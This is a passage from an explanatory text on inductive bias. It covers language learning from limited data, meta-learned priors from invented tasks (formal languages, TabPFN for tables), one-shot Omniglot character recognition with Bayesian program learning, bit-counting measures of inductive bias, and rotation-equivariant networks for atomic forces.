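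Children also have information that text leaves out, such as intonation, what the speaker means and what is going on around them. Blind children learn language, so sight, at least, can't be essential. But children have to find the words in a stream of sound, while the networks get them already separated. It is also uncertain how much of a child's experience the training text represents. Yedetore and colleagues regard their text as near the low end of what an American child hears by the age of three, while Lan and colleagues, who assume 11 million words a year, count it as ten months' worth.

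A single general-purpose network that reliably learned the question rule from 10 million words would refute the claim that those words are too poor to teach it. Failures, however many, only make the claim more plausible, because the next design might succeed. So far no network has learned the rule from realistic text, and the one that came closest on invented languages was given the correct grammatical structure of every sentence. Lan and colleagues say a better experiment would use a learner that can write any grammar or computer program, has no preference for the grammars of human languages, and produces rules that researchers can read. Such learners exist, but they can currently handle only very small amounts of text.

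## Networks given a prior by training on invented tasks

Neural networks can handle far more text than learners that search for grammars, and researchers can also choose a network's bias. They express the bias in a program that invents tasks, then train the network on those tasks before giving it a real one.

### How invented tasks become a prior

The method has three steps:

1. Write a program that invents tasks at random. It should invent a task more often the likelier its author thinks that kind of task is, which makes the program a prior.
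2. Run the program many times. Each run produces one task, with some examples and some further cases whose answers the program holds back.
3. Train a network to predict the held-back answers from the examples.

This training pushes the network towards the predictions that Bayes' rule would make, even though nobody gives it the rule. Suppose a program picks a coin that is equally likely to be fair or to have heads on both sides, tosses it four times and hides the last toss. In 1,600 runs, about 800 coins are two-headed, and all of these start with three heads. So do about 100 of the 800 fair coins. The network receives the same input for all 900 of these coins, so it must make the same prediction for each. The hidden toss is heads for all 800 two-headed coins and about 50 of the fair ones, which is 94.4 per cent of the 900. The network's average penalty is therefore lowest if it gives heads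 a probability of 94.4 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the same figure, because after three heads the coin is two-headed with probability 8/9, and 8/9 + (1/9 × 1/2) = 17/18.

The general argument is only slightly longer. For examples D and a new case x, the Bayesian prediction is

p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, φ) P(φ | D),

where φ runs over all the tasks the program can invent. Suppose the network predicts q(y) and pays the usual penalty of −log q(y) when the answer is y. Over all the invented tasks that produce the same D and x, its average penalty is

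−Σ p(y | x, D) log q(y) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

H(p) is the uncertainty that no predictor could remove. KL(p‖q) measures how far the network's prediction is from the Bayesian one, and is zero only when they are the same. Training can therefore lower the average penalty only by bringing the network's predictions closer to the Bayesian ones.

This holds only for tasks the program invents. Suppose the real coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time. After the first tail, an exact Bayesian with this prior concludes that the coin is fair, and keeps predicting 50 per cent even after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses. A trained network might not even make that prediction, because the program would practically never produce such a sequence, so training hardly affected what the network predicts after one.

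There are two common ways to build such a network, both called meta-learning, or learning to learn. In the first, the examples are part of the network's input, and its weights never change after the initial training. The derivation above applies directly to this design. In the second, the network still learns each new task by adjusting its weights, and the training on invented tasks only finds good starting weights.

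### When a learned bias should carry over

The computer scientist Jonathan Baxter worked out a theory of this before either design was in use. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000) gives the learner a family of hypothesis classes instead of one, and a supply of related tasks, which Baxter calls an environment. The learner looks for a class that contains good solutions to many of the tasks. If it has practised on enough of them, that class will probably also contain good solutions to new tasks from the same environment.

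For neural networks that learn which features of their input to use, Baxter showed that the number of examples needed per task grows no faster than

a + b/n,

where n is the number of tasks, a is the number of examples a task would need if the learner already had the right features, and b measures how complex the possible sets of features are. To see what this means, ignore constant factors and let a be 50 and b be 10,000. A learner with one task needs 10,050 examples. With 100 tasks it needs 150 for each, and with 10,000 tasks it needs 51. Learning the bias costs 10,000 examples in total, and the tasks share that cost. Baxter also cites an experiment in which a program learned how to measure the similarity of characters from 400 Japanese characters, and then successfully used the same measure on 2,600 others.

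A program that invents tasks can make n as large as computing time allows, so the b/n term nearly disappears. The weak point is then that the new task must come from the same environment. If it doesn't, the no-free-lunch argument about past tasks applies, and practice on them guarantees nothing about performance on the new one. Baxter's guarantee, like the Bayesian derivation, covers only other tasks from the same program. English and hospital records don't come from such a program, so only experiments can show whether the bias suits them.

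### Learning formal languages from a few strings

Thomas McCoy's earlier networks had needed correct sentence trees to learn the question rule, so he later tried supplying a bias through invented tasks instead. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) used a program to invent formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. The program randomly combines a few building blocks that put pieces one after another, choose between two pieces, or repeat a piece any number of times. For example, "one A, then one or more Cs, then F or B" gives ACF, ACB, ACCF and so on. Languages that need fewer blocks come up more often, so the prior favours simple descriptions.

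The two most interesting blocks are recursion and synchrony. Recursion can add copies at the end (AB, ABAB, ABABAB), as in "under the vase on the table in the library", or nest them inside each other (AB, AABB, AAABBB). Synchrony makes separate parts of a string correspond, for instance by requiring a B in the last part wherever the first part has an A.

McCoy and Griffiths trained the starting weights of an LSTM. For each of 25,000 invented languages, they copied the network, trained the copy on between 10 and 200 strings, and tested it on new strings from the same language. They then adjusted the original's weights so that a fresh copy would learn that language better. The network did substantially worse when they trained it on all 25,000 languages at once in the ordinary way, which optimizes it to predict an average language well rather than to learn any one of them quickly.

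They tested the trained network on 56 other languages, using from 1 to 10,000 strings of each. They compared it with a Bayesian learner by Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi, which searches for a short rule that explains the strings and can learn many such languages from ten or fewer strings. The trained network needed nearly as few strings as the Bayesian learner, while an identical network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many to do as well. The trained network was also much faster, taking at most five minutes per language, while the Bayesian learner took between one minute and seven days.

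To check that the building blocks were responsible, McCoy and Griffiths removed recursion from the program and trained new networks. These did much worse on eight test languages that require recursion. On eight others that require both recursion and synchrony, removing either block hurt performance about equally. So the building blocks the designers supplied explain much of the network's advantage on these languages. In an earlier version of the study (McCoy and Griffiths 2023), they point out that the program that generated all the training languages was a single 21-kilobyte file, whereas ordinary language models pretrain on hundreds of gigabytes of text. The file contains very little information, but linguists' knowledge of syntax inspired the choice of blocks.

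The network's prior differed somewhat from the Bayesian learner's. When McCoy and Griffiths sampled 10,000 languages from Yang and Piantadosi's prior, 94.4 per cent contained only one string. This doesn't hurt a learner that scores candidate rules, because the strings it sees quickly eliminate the trivial ones. But a network that learns by practising on samples would have spent nearly all its training on one-string languages, so McCoy and Griffiths wrote a different program to generate them.

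### Does the network have a prior?

Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, object that good starting weights aren't a prior. A Bayesian learner's prior continues to influence its conclusions however long it runs. McCoy and Griffiths's network starts with good weights, but from then on its training rewards only fitting the strings.

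McCoy and Griffiths stopped training after 6 passes through the data when it contained 10 strings and after 15 passes when it contained 100. Well and colleagues continued to 55 passes. The network kept getting better at the strings it trained on and worse at new ones, most clearly for languages with a wide variety of strings.

One could reply that stopping early is part of the bias, because a network that takes only a few training steps ends up near where it started. This amounts to a soft preference for nearby solutions. Researchers have proved something like this for simple linear models, but Well and colleagues point out that the proof doesn't cover LSTMs and that the method doesn't determine how many passes are right.

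They also think the original scoring overstated the network's performance, because it covered only the 25 most frequent strings. They retested it on the language AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on, where a learner has to count the As to know when the Bs should stop.

| Training strings | Most As in a training string | Most As for which the network stopped correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 39 |
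| 1,000 | 16 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 45 |

The Bayesian learner found the exact rule from 1,000 strings, so it has no length limit. The network does have one, and it barely depends on how much data the network gets, so the network seems to have learned to count approximately instead of finding the rule. The original scoring missed this problem because strings with more than 38 As turn up only about once in five million.

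But the first row also shows how strong the network's bias is. After ten strings with at most four As, it handled strings with 51 As, which it can't have learned from those ten strings. In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) found that practice on invented languages gives a network useful mechanisms, such as counters, but no general preference for simple languages. This may explain the ability. They also found that practising on one well-chosen language could help as much as practising on 5,000. If this is right, McCoy and Griffiths gave the network a strong and useful bias, but not the one they had written down.

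### From formal languages to English

McCoy and Griffiths then trained their network on 8.6 million words of speech to children, collected by Yedetore and colleagues. The invented languages had at most ten symbols and the English text has 17,096 different words, so they replaced the network's input and output layers with randomly initialized ones and kept the rest.

They measured the result by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The network with practice on invented tasks scored 19.66, the one without it 19.75, and a model that counts five-word sequences 24.4. The improvement from practice was statistically reliable but tiny, as expected when there is enough text to outweigh the bias.

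The gap was often wider with less text. The largest improvement came in small networks trained on one thirty-second of the text, about 270,000 words, where practice lowered perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2. But large networks gained little from practice when they had very little text, perhaps because they first needed enough English to adapt weights trained on only ten symbols.

Practice on invented tasks raised accuracy by around one percentage point or less on four sets of minimal pairs. Much of the gain on two of the sets came from sentences with repeated structure, such as the pair "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue" and "The book was on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". With these sentences excluded, the two networks scored about the same on the set with plausible sentences, at 73.1 per cent with practice and 73.3 without.

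Networks that had practised without the recursion block did worse on these sentences on average, but so did networks that had practised without synchrony. It is therefore unclear whether the recursion block explains the result. McCoy and Griffiths had predicted that synchrony would make a network assign a higher probability to repeats of a sentence it had just seen. Practised networks did this more than unpractised ones, but those that had practised without synchrony did it just as much. McCoy and Griffiths conclude that their method reliably installs the intended bias for languages like those the networks practised on, and that its effects on anything else are less predictable.

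*Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, another comment on the study, argues that the simulations don't show that the network learns English rapidly. The results support this, because a one-point gain after 8.6 million words is far too small to explain how children learn rules that networks without practice on invented tasks miss.

### Predicting from small tables

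The method has been most successful on a more mundane problem, filling in missing values in a table. Much of the world's data is in tables, for example with a row for each patient, columns for age and blood pressure, and a final column for the diagnosis, which is unknown for some patients. For about twenty years the best programs for predicting such a column were gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees.

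Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained a transformer called TabPFN on about 100 million invented tables and no real ones. It takes in a whole table and predicts the missing answers in a single pass, without changing its weights. The researchers describe this as approximate Bayesian prediction, with the program that invents the tables as the prior.

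That program first chooses the table's size and difficulty, then draws a random diagram of causes and effects. It feeds random numbers in at the starting points and passes them along the arrows. Each arrow applies a function, such as a small neural network, a decision tree or a sorting into categories, and adds noise. The program then picks some points in the diagram as columns and another as the answer. Some columns may be irrelevant because they come from parts of the diagram with no connection to the answer. The program also distorts some columns and leaves gaps in others.

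So the prior contains no knowledge of medicine or chemistry, but it assumes that the columns and the answer come from a common system of fairly simple, noisy causes. It is domain-general in that it applies to any subject, but only for data in tables.

Hollmann and colleagues compared TabPFN with CatBoost, the strongest of the tree programs, on 57 real tables with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. They scaled the scores on each table from 0 for the worst method to 1 for the best, which exaggerates small differences.

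| | TabPFN, default settings | CatBoost, default settings | CatBoost, tuned for up to 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a category | 0.939 | 0.752 | 0.822 |
| Predicting a number | 0.923 | 0.872 | 0.875 |

TabPFN took 2.8 seconds on average to predict a category. It also matched default CatBoost with half the rows, so on these tables its prior helped about as much as doubling the data. Its lead didn't depend much on table size within this range. Hollmann and colleagues expected tree-based programs to do better on tables with more than 10,000 rows, or when the numerical answers jump abruptly.

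### Larger tables and unfamiliar ones

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by the company that develops the model, gives the size limits of successive versions.

| Version | Year | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 2023 | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFN v2 (the version above) | 2025 | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | 2026 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |

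Sources differ on how large a table these models can handle. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists a maximum of 50,000 rows for TabPFN-2.5, and only 200 columns for TabPFN-3 when the table has a million rows.

Models of this kind now beat tree-based models on standard collections of small and medium-sized tables, where the rows to predict are a random sample of the same table. They can do this on subjects their designers never had in mind. For example, *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) applies TabPFN-3 and 3.5 to the kinds of materials used in explosives, without further training.

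The models have had more trouble when the rows to predict differ from the rows with answers, as when someone wants predictions for a new hospital or for next year. According to Prior Labs, Lennart Purucker and colleagues found in 2026 that even the best models of this type fell behind carefully tuned conventional ones on such problems. These models also fell behind on tables with very many rows or columns, and on tables containing text or columns with a great many categories.

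Baxter's theory predicts this if the program seldom invented such tables. Prior Labs therefore changed the program for TabPFN-3.5 so that it invents more tables with many columns and many categories, and some where the rows to predict belong to a different group from the rest. TabPFN-3.5 ranks first overall on BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes these harder cases. Tuned ensembles of ordinary neural networks still lead on new groups, later dates and large tables, but TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of them on new groups and later dates for tables of up to 100,000 rows. One can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new invented tables, because Prior Labs also redesigned how the network reads each cell and gave it about four times as many weights.

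*Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares TabPFN-3 with the tree program XGBoost on medical data. TabPFN-3 scored higher on tables about diabetes (0.842 against 0.828) and heart disease (0.901 against 0.885). XGBoost scored higher on two large collections of intensive-care records, MIMIC (0.819 against 0.792) and eICU (0.792 against 0.759). More data may have made up for XGBoost's weaker bias on the intensive-care records, or those records may be unlike the invented tables. Training both programs on smaller and smaller samples of the same records would help distinguish these explanations, because if size is the reason, TabPFN-3 should overtake XGBoost as the samples shrink.

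### Music and invented grammars before language

Language modellers have tried a simpler version of the idea, training a network in the ordinary way on artificial or non-linguistic sequences and then on text. This procedure doesn't reward quick learning, so it resembles the method that did badly in McCoy and Griffiths's comparison. Its effect on grammar has been small. According to *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues, 2026), Hu and colleagues found limited gains in 2025 on BLiMP, a large set of minimal pairs, and training on brackets helped inconsistently on PoSH-Bench.

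Veitsman and colleagues first trained networks on piano music, protein sequences, cellular automata, or sentences from an invented grammar whose rules came from parsed English text. Cellular automata are rows of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. As a control, other networks started with random numbers. All the networks then trained on the same mixture of English, Dutch and Chinese from BabyLM.

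Training first on music, the invented grammars or the simpler cellular automata helped networks most with predicting the next word. The best of these networks needed about 60 per cent as much data, counting the music or grammar as well as the text, to match the final performance of a network trained only on text. Their weights also changed less during the language training, which suggests that they started closer to a good solution. But even training first on random numbers helped a little, so part of the benefit may not come from structure in the data.

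None of this reliably improved the networks' scores on tests of grammar, reading and knowledge. Where a score rose, it rose by about one percentage point. Although the invented grammar's rules came from real English, a network can predict the next symbol in that grammar fairly well without learning anything that helps it with, say, yes/no questions. Learning to predict sequences in general improves the average prediction, and most predictions in ordinary text don't depend on difficult grammar.

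Veitsman and colleagues also trained some networks on English Wikipedia first. These networks predicted the mixed text far better than any of the others, and only training first on Wikipedia reliably raised the English and Dutch test scores. It helped because it gave the networks more of the language they had to learn, which a child short of data doesn't have.

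## Recognising a handwritten character from one example

Someone who can write English can usually look at a single letter of an unfamiliar alphabet and pick out the same letter in another person's handwriting. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) describes a program that does this about as well as people. The program starts with a lot of knowledge about how people write. Lake and his colleagues also tested versions with parts of that knowledge removed, which shows fairly precisely what each part contributed.

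### The Omniglot test

Lake and colleagues collected Omniglot, a data set of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets. Most of the alphabets are real scripts, such as Hebrew and Korean, but a few are invented, such as the one in the television series *Futurama*. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, copied the printed characters with a mouse or trackpad, so Omniglot records how each character was drawn as well as the finished image. Thirty "background" alphabets, with 964 characters, give a learner general experience of writing, and the other twenty are for testing.

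In each question of the main test, the learner sees twenty characters from a new alphabet, each drawn once by the same person. It then sees another person's drawing of one of the twenty and has to say which character it is. Lake and colleagues used 400 questions, forty for each of ten alphabets. Random guessing gives an error rate of 95 per cent.

### A character as a program for drawing it

The method is called Bayesian program learning, or BPL. It represents a character as a short program for moving a pen, which is built in three steps:

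1. Choose the number of strokes. A stroke begins when the pen touches the page and ends when it lifts.
2. Build each stroke from simpler movements, separated by brief pauses, which come from a library of 1,250. The choice of each movement depends on the one before.
3. Choose where each stroke starts. It can start at the beginning of an earlier stroke, at the end of one, somewhere along one, or independently of the others.

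Running the program produces a drawing. Each run slightly changes the shape and size of the movements, shifts and rescales the whole character, and puts ink on a grid of 105 by 105 pixels. One program can therefore produce many versions of a character, much as a person never writes a letter exactly the same way twice. If ψ is the program, θ the details of one drawing and I the image, their joint probability is

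P(ψ) × P(θ | ψ) × P(I | θ).

P(ψ) is the prior over characters, P(θ | ψ) describes how much drawings of the same character vary, and P(I | θ) describes how ink falls on the page. The designers wrote the general form of all three by hand and estimated most of the parameter values from the background alphabets. The *Supplementary Material for Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015) gives the details.

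| | Written by hand | Learned from the background alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | Characters consist of strokes, and strokes consist of smooth movements separated by pauses | How many of each are usual, which movements are common, and which tend to follow which |
| Relations | The four ways a stroke can start | How often each occurs (along an earlier stroke 50%, independently 34%, at an end 11%, at a beginning 5%) |
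| Variation | Drawings of one character differ in shape, size, position and where strokes join | By how much they differ |

The library came from about 55,000 recorded pen movements. The neural networks Lake and colleagues used for comparison trained only on images, so they had less information about the same characters.

### Scoring one image

To recognise a character, BPL works backwards from an image to the movements that could have made it. It first thins the lines to a width of one pixel. It then traces them at random, tending to go straight on at junctions, until it has covered every line. It repeats this until it has 150 ways of drawing the character or 100 different strokes. After some fine-tuning, it keeps the five most probable programs for drawing the character.

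It then tries to make each of the five programs produce the new drawing. It can adjust the size, position and exact shape of the movements, but the strokes and their relations stay the same. Leaving out an averaging step, the score is

P(new drawing | example) ≈ Σ wᵢ × max P(new drawing | θ) P(θ | ψᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight of program ψᵢ and the maximum is over all adjustments θ. A program for a cross can be adjusted to fit a sloppy cross at little cost, but only a very improbable adjustment would make it fit a circle. In one example that Lake and colleagues illustrate, the matching drawing has a log score of −646 and two others have −1,276 and −1,794. BPL also does the comparison in reverse, fitting programs for the new drawing to the example, and combines the two results. With an exact search this would make no difference, but BPL's search is approximate, and using both directions worked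 better in pilot tests.

### Which part of the prior did the work

| Learner | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| People | 4.5% |
| BPL | 3.3% |
| BPL without learned preferences about strokes, relations and positions | 3.5% |
| BPL that allows too much variation between drawings | 11.0% |
| BPL that draws every character as a single line | 14.0% |
| Siamese network | 8.0% |
| Convolutional network | 13.5% |
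| Hierarchical deep model | 34.8% |
| Comparison of ink positions, with no learning | 38.8% |

The Siamese network had learned to judge whether two images show the same character. The convolutional network had learned to tell the 964 background characters apart, and it matched new characters by comparing the features it had learned for that task. The hierarchical deep model learns a library of reusable parts but does not represent how a pen draws them. The difference between BPL and people is too small to mean much. BPL gave about 13 wrong answers in 400 and people about 18, and the people were answering quickly with no reward for accuracy.

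In the ablation with a 3.5 per cent error rate, Lake and colleagues made all movement shapes, sizes and starting positions equally likely and removed the relations between strokes. BPL then made about one more mistake in 400 questions, so most of what it had learned about the background characters was irrelevant to recognising new ones. They conclude that a fairly general notion of parts may be enough for this test.

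The other two ablations increased errors much more. When Lake and colleagues tripled the amount of variation allowed between drawings of the same character, BPL made more than three times as many mistakes. To match handwritten characters, a learner has to know which differences come from the writer's hand and which make a different character, and that depends on a few numbers estimated from the background alphabets. The single-line version, which had to treat each character as one continuous stroke, made about four times as many mistakes. BPL's accuracy therefore depended heavily on both the hand-coded assumption that characters have several parts and a good estimate of how much handwriting varies.

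This also explains why BPL needed so little background experience. Lake and colleagues retrained it twice, each time on a different set of five alphabets, and its error rates were 4.3 and 4.0 per cent. The convolutional network's error rates rose to 24.0 and 22.3 per cent.

None of these ablations shows how much the assumption of a pen contributes to BPL's performance, because even the single-line version represents a character as a pen's path and uses the same model of ink. The neural networks don't assume a pen, but they differ from BPL in so many other ways that comparing them with it can't isolate the effect of this assumption. The test with tripled variation is also harsher than an ordinary ablation, because it gives BPL a wrong assumption instead of removing one.

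The learned preferences matter more when BPL has to draw something new. Lake and colleagues asked people to tell its drawings from human ones. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements, where 50 is what guessing would give.

| Task | BPL | No learned preferences | Single line | Too much variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a new example of a character | 52 | 54 | 65 | 80 |
| Invent a character in the style of an alphabet | 49 | 69 | – | – |
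| Invent any character | 51 | 64 | 68 | – |

BPL depends much more on its prior when it generates a new character than when it copies an image, because the image already determines most of the strokes.

### How much of the answer the designers supplied

A program that assumes from the start that characters are made of pen strokes has arguably been given most of the answer already. Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman made a general case for giving machines rich starting knowledge in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), and two of the published replies raised this objection.

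Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues (2017) write in *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* that BPL worked on Omniglot because its designers could intuit a suitable model based on strokes. They doubt that anyone could write a comparable model of human dialogue or ice skating. Lake and colleagues had criticised a rival neural network for needing extensive pretraining. Botvinick and colleagues reply that BPL also depends on pretraining, in the form of its designers' experience of the world. Hansen, Lampinen and colleagues add in *Building on prior knowledge without building it in* that a modeller can choose starting knowledge to suit a narrow problem. Evolution might explain some kinds of starting knowledge, but not knowledge about writing, which people invented too recently.

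Lake and colleagues conceded in 2015 that BPL's knowledge of how characters are produced is "prewired", and suggested that a deeper kind of learning might one day acquire it. In 2019 they defended building this knowledge in. They argued that people never learn anything from scratch, so the aim should be to learn from a little background experience plus whatever biases people bring to the task. They called BPL's strong assumptions controversial but so far necessary for learning from such limited experience.

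This is a good defence of BPL as a model of adults, who have used pens for years before the test. Some evidence from psychology also suggests that people recognise new characters partly by working out how to draw them. But this doesn't answer the objection about credit. BPL shows that knowledge of strokes and one image are enough to recognise a character, and most of the information it uses was in place before it was given the image.

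The case also clearly illustrates Pearl's distinction between prior and innate knowledge. Some of the knowledge people use to learn a new character seems to be specific to writing, such as knowledge of pens, but nobody thinks this knowledge is innate.

### Networks with less built in

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) reviewed other researchers' work with the data set in *The Omniglot challenge*. Many neural networks had low error rates, but usually on an easier version of the test, in which the twenty characters come from different alphabets and so look less alike. Researchers had also used data augmentation to enlarge the background set from 964 characters to 3,856, by counting each character rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees as a new one.

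| | Original test, 30 background alphabets | Original test, 5 background alphabets | Original test, 30 alphabets plus rotated characters | Easier test, 40 alphabets plus rotated characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% | – | – |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| Recursive cortical network | 7.3% | – | – | – |
| Attentive recurrent comparator | – | – | 1.5% | 2.5% |

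A prototypical network converts each image into a list of numbers and picks the example whose list is closest to the new image's. It gets its bias by meta-learning, training on many small one-shot tests made from the background characters. In published results on the easier test, it looked nearly as good as BPL. When Lake and colleagues retrained it for the original test, it made four times as many mistakes as BPL, and about seven times as many when both had only five background alphabets.

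The attentive recurrent comparator, which looks back and forth between two images, did better than both BPL and people. It has no built-in knowledge of strokes, so on this test a weaker bias with more data can do as well as a strong one. Its training also included randomly stretched, slanted and shifted copies of the characters, each labelled as the same character as the original. The network's designers chose these distortions, and so supplied some knowledge of how much drawings of a character can vary, which BPL depended on more than anything except its separate strokes.

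Lake and colleagues accept such distortions as a rough substitute for what the human visual system already does. They object more to the rotated characters, because most people know only one or a few alphabets and the original background set already has 30. They also point out that no new model had attempted all five Omniglot tasks, which include inventing characters and working out how a person drew one.

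By 2024, deep networks were close to perfect at the recognition task, according to *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for 'True' One-Shot Concept Learning* (Zou and Kurtz, 2024). Zou and Kurtz wanted to see how far a learner could get with no background alphabets. Their program groups the inked pixels of its one example into a few overlapping clusters, which roughly correspond to parts of the character. It then samples extra points from these clusters to make a fuller version of the character. To classify a new drawing, it makes a fuller version of that too and measures how much the two overlap, subtracting a penalty for the parts that don't and allowing for small shifts.

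Zou and Kurtz call the program's accuracy impressive but short of the best. A second stage trains a small network on drawings generated from the clusters, and human judges generally couldn't tell the new characters it produces from human ones. Zou and Kurtz don't claim to have built a blank slate, since the program assumes that a character is a set of points with a few local parts. This is a much weaker assumption than BPL's, which is that characters are made of strokes. The program's success fits Lake and colleagues' suggestion that a general notion of parts helps a great deal in recognition.

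### Counting the supplied answer in bits

The argument over BPL would be easier to settle if there were a way to measure how much knowledge a task requires beyond its data. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, proposed one. They start with a very broad space of hypotheses, take those that fit the training data, and ask what fraction also do well on new cases. The inductive bias that the task requires is

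I = −log₂ P(error on new cases ≤ ε | the hypothesis fits the training data).

If one fitting hypothesis in 1,024 does well, the task requires ten bits, because a designer has to halve the list ten times to leave only good ones. The finite-class formula gives the number of examples a learner needs with a given class, whereas this one gives the amount of narrowing a learner needs with given data.

The modulo-19 example, with observations f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, is small enough to calculate exactly. Suppose the true function is f(x) = x, and a learned function counts as correct only if it matches this one on every input.

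| Hypothesis space | Functions that fit the observations | Right everywhere | Bits required |
|---|---|---|---|
| All functions | 19¹⁶ | 1 | 68 |
| Polynomials with powers up to x³ | 19 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Straight lines | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The rigged family x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ | 1 | 0 | Infinite |

The number of bits required ranges from zero to infinity across the rows, although the data and the true function are the same in each. Tolerating mistakes lowers the number. If the function may be wrong on one of the nineteen numbers, 289 of the functions in the top row qualify, and only 60 bits are required. The number of bits also doesn't measure how much a designer has to write. "Use a straight line" is a short instruction, but it gives a learner choosing among all functions the full 68 bits.

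Nobody can count every hypothesis for a real task, so in 2023 Boopathy and colleagues derived an approximate upper bound. Their hypothesis space contains all functions that don't vary too rapidly as the input changes. The bound is around 10⁴¹ bits for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories, and around 10¹⁴⁵ bits for the twenty-character Omniglot test. Omniglot's figure is larger because the input to each problem is a set of twenty images, and the number of possible functions grows exponentially with the number of ways in which inputs can differ. Boopathy and colleagues acknowledge that these figures far exceed the size of any practical model and depend critically on the limit they set on how rapidly functions can vary.

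A year later, Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, replaced the bound with an estimate. They drew many hypotheses that had been fitted to the training data, measured their errors on new cases, and fitted a smooth curve to the distribution of errors. The curve gives the probability of drawing a hypothesis as good as the target. They did this for two hypothesis spaces. One is a kernel space, a very flexible set of functions based on little more than the assumption that similar inputs have similar outputs. The other contains the functions that an ordinary nine-layer neural network learns through training.

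| Task | Upper bound from 2023 | Kernel space | Neural-network space |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.48 × 10¹⁶ | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3.43 × 10³² | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Omniglot, one example each of five characters | 1.79 × 10¹⁴⁵ | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

Choosing a neural network supplies nearly all the bits of inductive bias that digit recognition requires, but only about a third of those required for Omniglot. Boopathy and colleagues attribute the difference to an ordinary network not starting with the form of the task, in which the new image relates to its answer as the example images relate to their labels. People get this form from the instructions, and networks designed for learning from few examples have it built in.

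The larger figures depend heavily on the fitted curve, because no one could ever observe a draw as rare as they imply. An estimate of 1,926 bits means that one draw in 2¹⁹²⁶ would be good enough. The choice of space matters even more. In the 2023 space, a simple linear classifier supplied 2.25 × 10³² bits on CIFAR-10, about two thirds as much as one of the best networks of the time. In the neural-network space, the same classifier supplied none, because randomly initialised networks did better after training.

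Boopathy and colleagues estimated the bias that a particular system supplies by putting its error rate into the same formula. This gave 1,800 bits for prototypical networks on Omniglot and 2,500 for each of two other methods. Any two systems with the same error rate on a task get the same figure, so BPL would match a network trained on thousands of rotated characters if they made equally many mistakes, even though BPL got its bias largely from designers who thought about pens and the network got its bias from training. The number of bits therefore can't settle the argument between Lake and colleagues and their critics, which is about where the bias came from.

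## Predicting forces between atoms with rotational symmetry built in

The dispute over handwritten characters was partly about whether designers should assume that letters consist of pen strokes. Some assumptions in physics are beyond dispute. When a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms rotate with it and its energy stays the same. This is exactly true of every molecule, but researchers disagree about whether it is worth building into a network, because a network might learn it from enough data.

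Chemists need to know the forces between atoms to simulate how the atoms move. They can calculate these forces from quantum mechanics, usually with an approximation called density functional theory, but this is so slow that most simulations cover only hundreds of atoms. A neural network that imitates the calculation runs many times faster. It learns from configurations, which are arrangements of atoms whose energy and forces chemists have already calculated from quantum mechanics. Each configuration takes a long time to calculate, so learning from few examples matters a great deal.

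### Two ways to supply the symmetry

A function f is equivariant under a group of transformations, such as all rotations, if

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

for every transformation g and every input x. Rotating a molecule and then predicting the forces gives the same result as predicting the forces and then rotating them. If the output stays the same when the input rotates, as energy does, the function is invariant.

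The simplest way to build in rotational symmetry is to let the network use only the distances between atoms. Rotation doesn't change distances, so it can't change the predicted energy. The force on an atom is the rate at which the energy falls as the atom moves, and forces calculated this way rotate with the atoms. But the network loses information about direction. An atom with two neighbours at the same distance gets the same messages from them whether they are side by side or on opposite sides.

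NequIP, a network that Batzner, Musaelian and colleagues (2022), in *E(3)-equivariant graph neural networks for data-efficient and accurate interatomic potentials*, introduced, keeps the directions. Each atom carries ordinary numbers, arrows (vectors) and more elaborate geometric objects called higher-order tensors. Their rotation order, l, is 0 for numbers, 1 for arrows, and 2 or more for the rest. In each layer, every atom collects messages from its neighbours. In the simplest case, these add up to an arrow

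v_i = Σ_j R(r_ij) r̂_ij,

where r_ij is the distance from atom i to its neighbour j, r̂_ij is an arrow of length one pointing towards that neighbour, and R is a function that the network learns. If the molecule rotates, the distances stay the same, so the values of R do too. Every arrow rotates, so their sum rotates. This holds whatever R is, which means that training can adjust R freely without breaking the symmetry. Higher orders work the same way, with functions called spherical harmonics in place of the arrows. Fixed formulas combine the results, much as two arrows can combine into a number (their dot product) or another arrow (their cross product).

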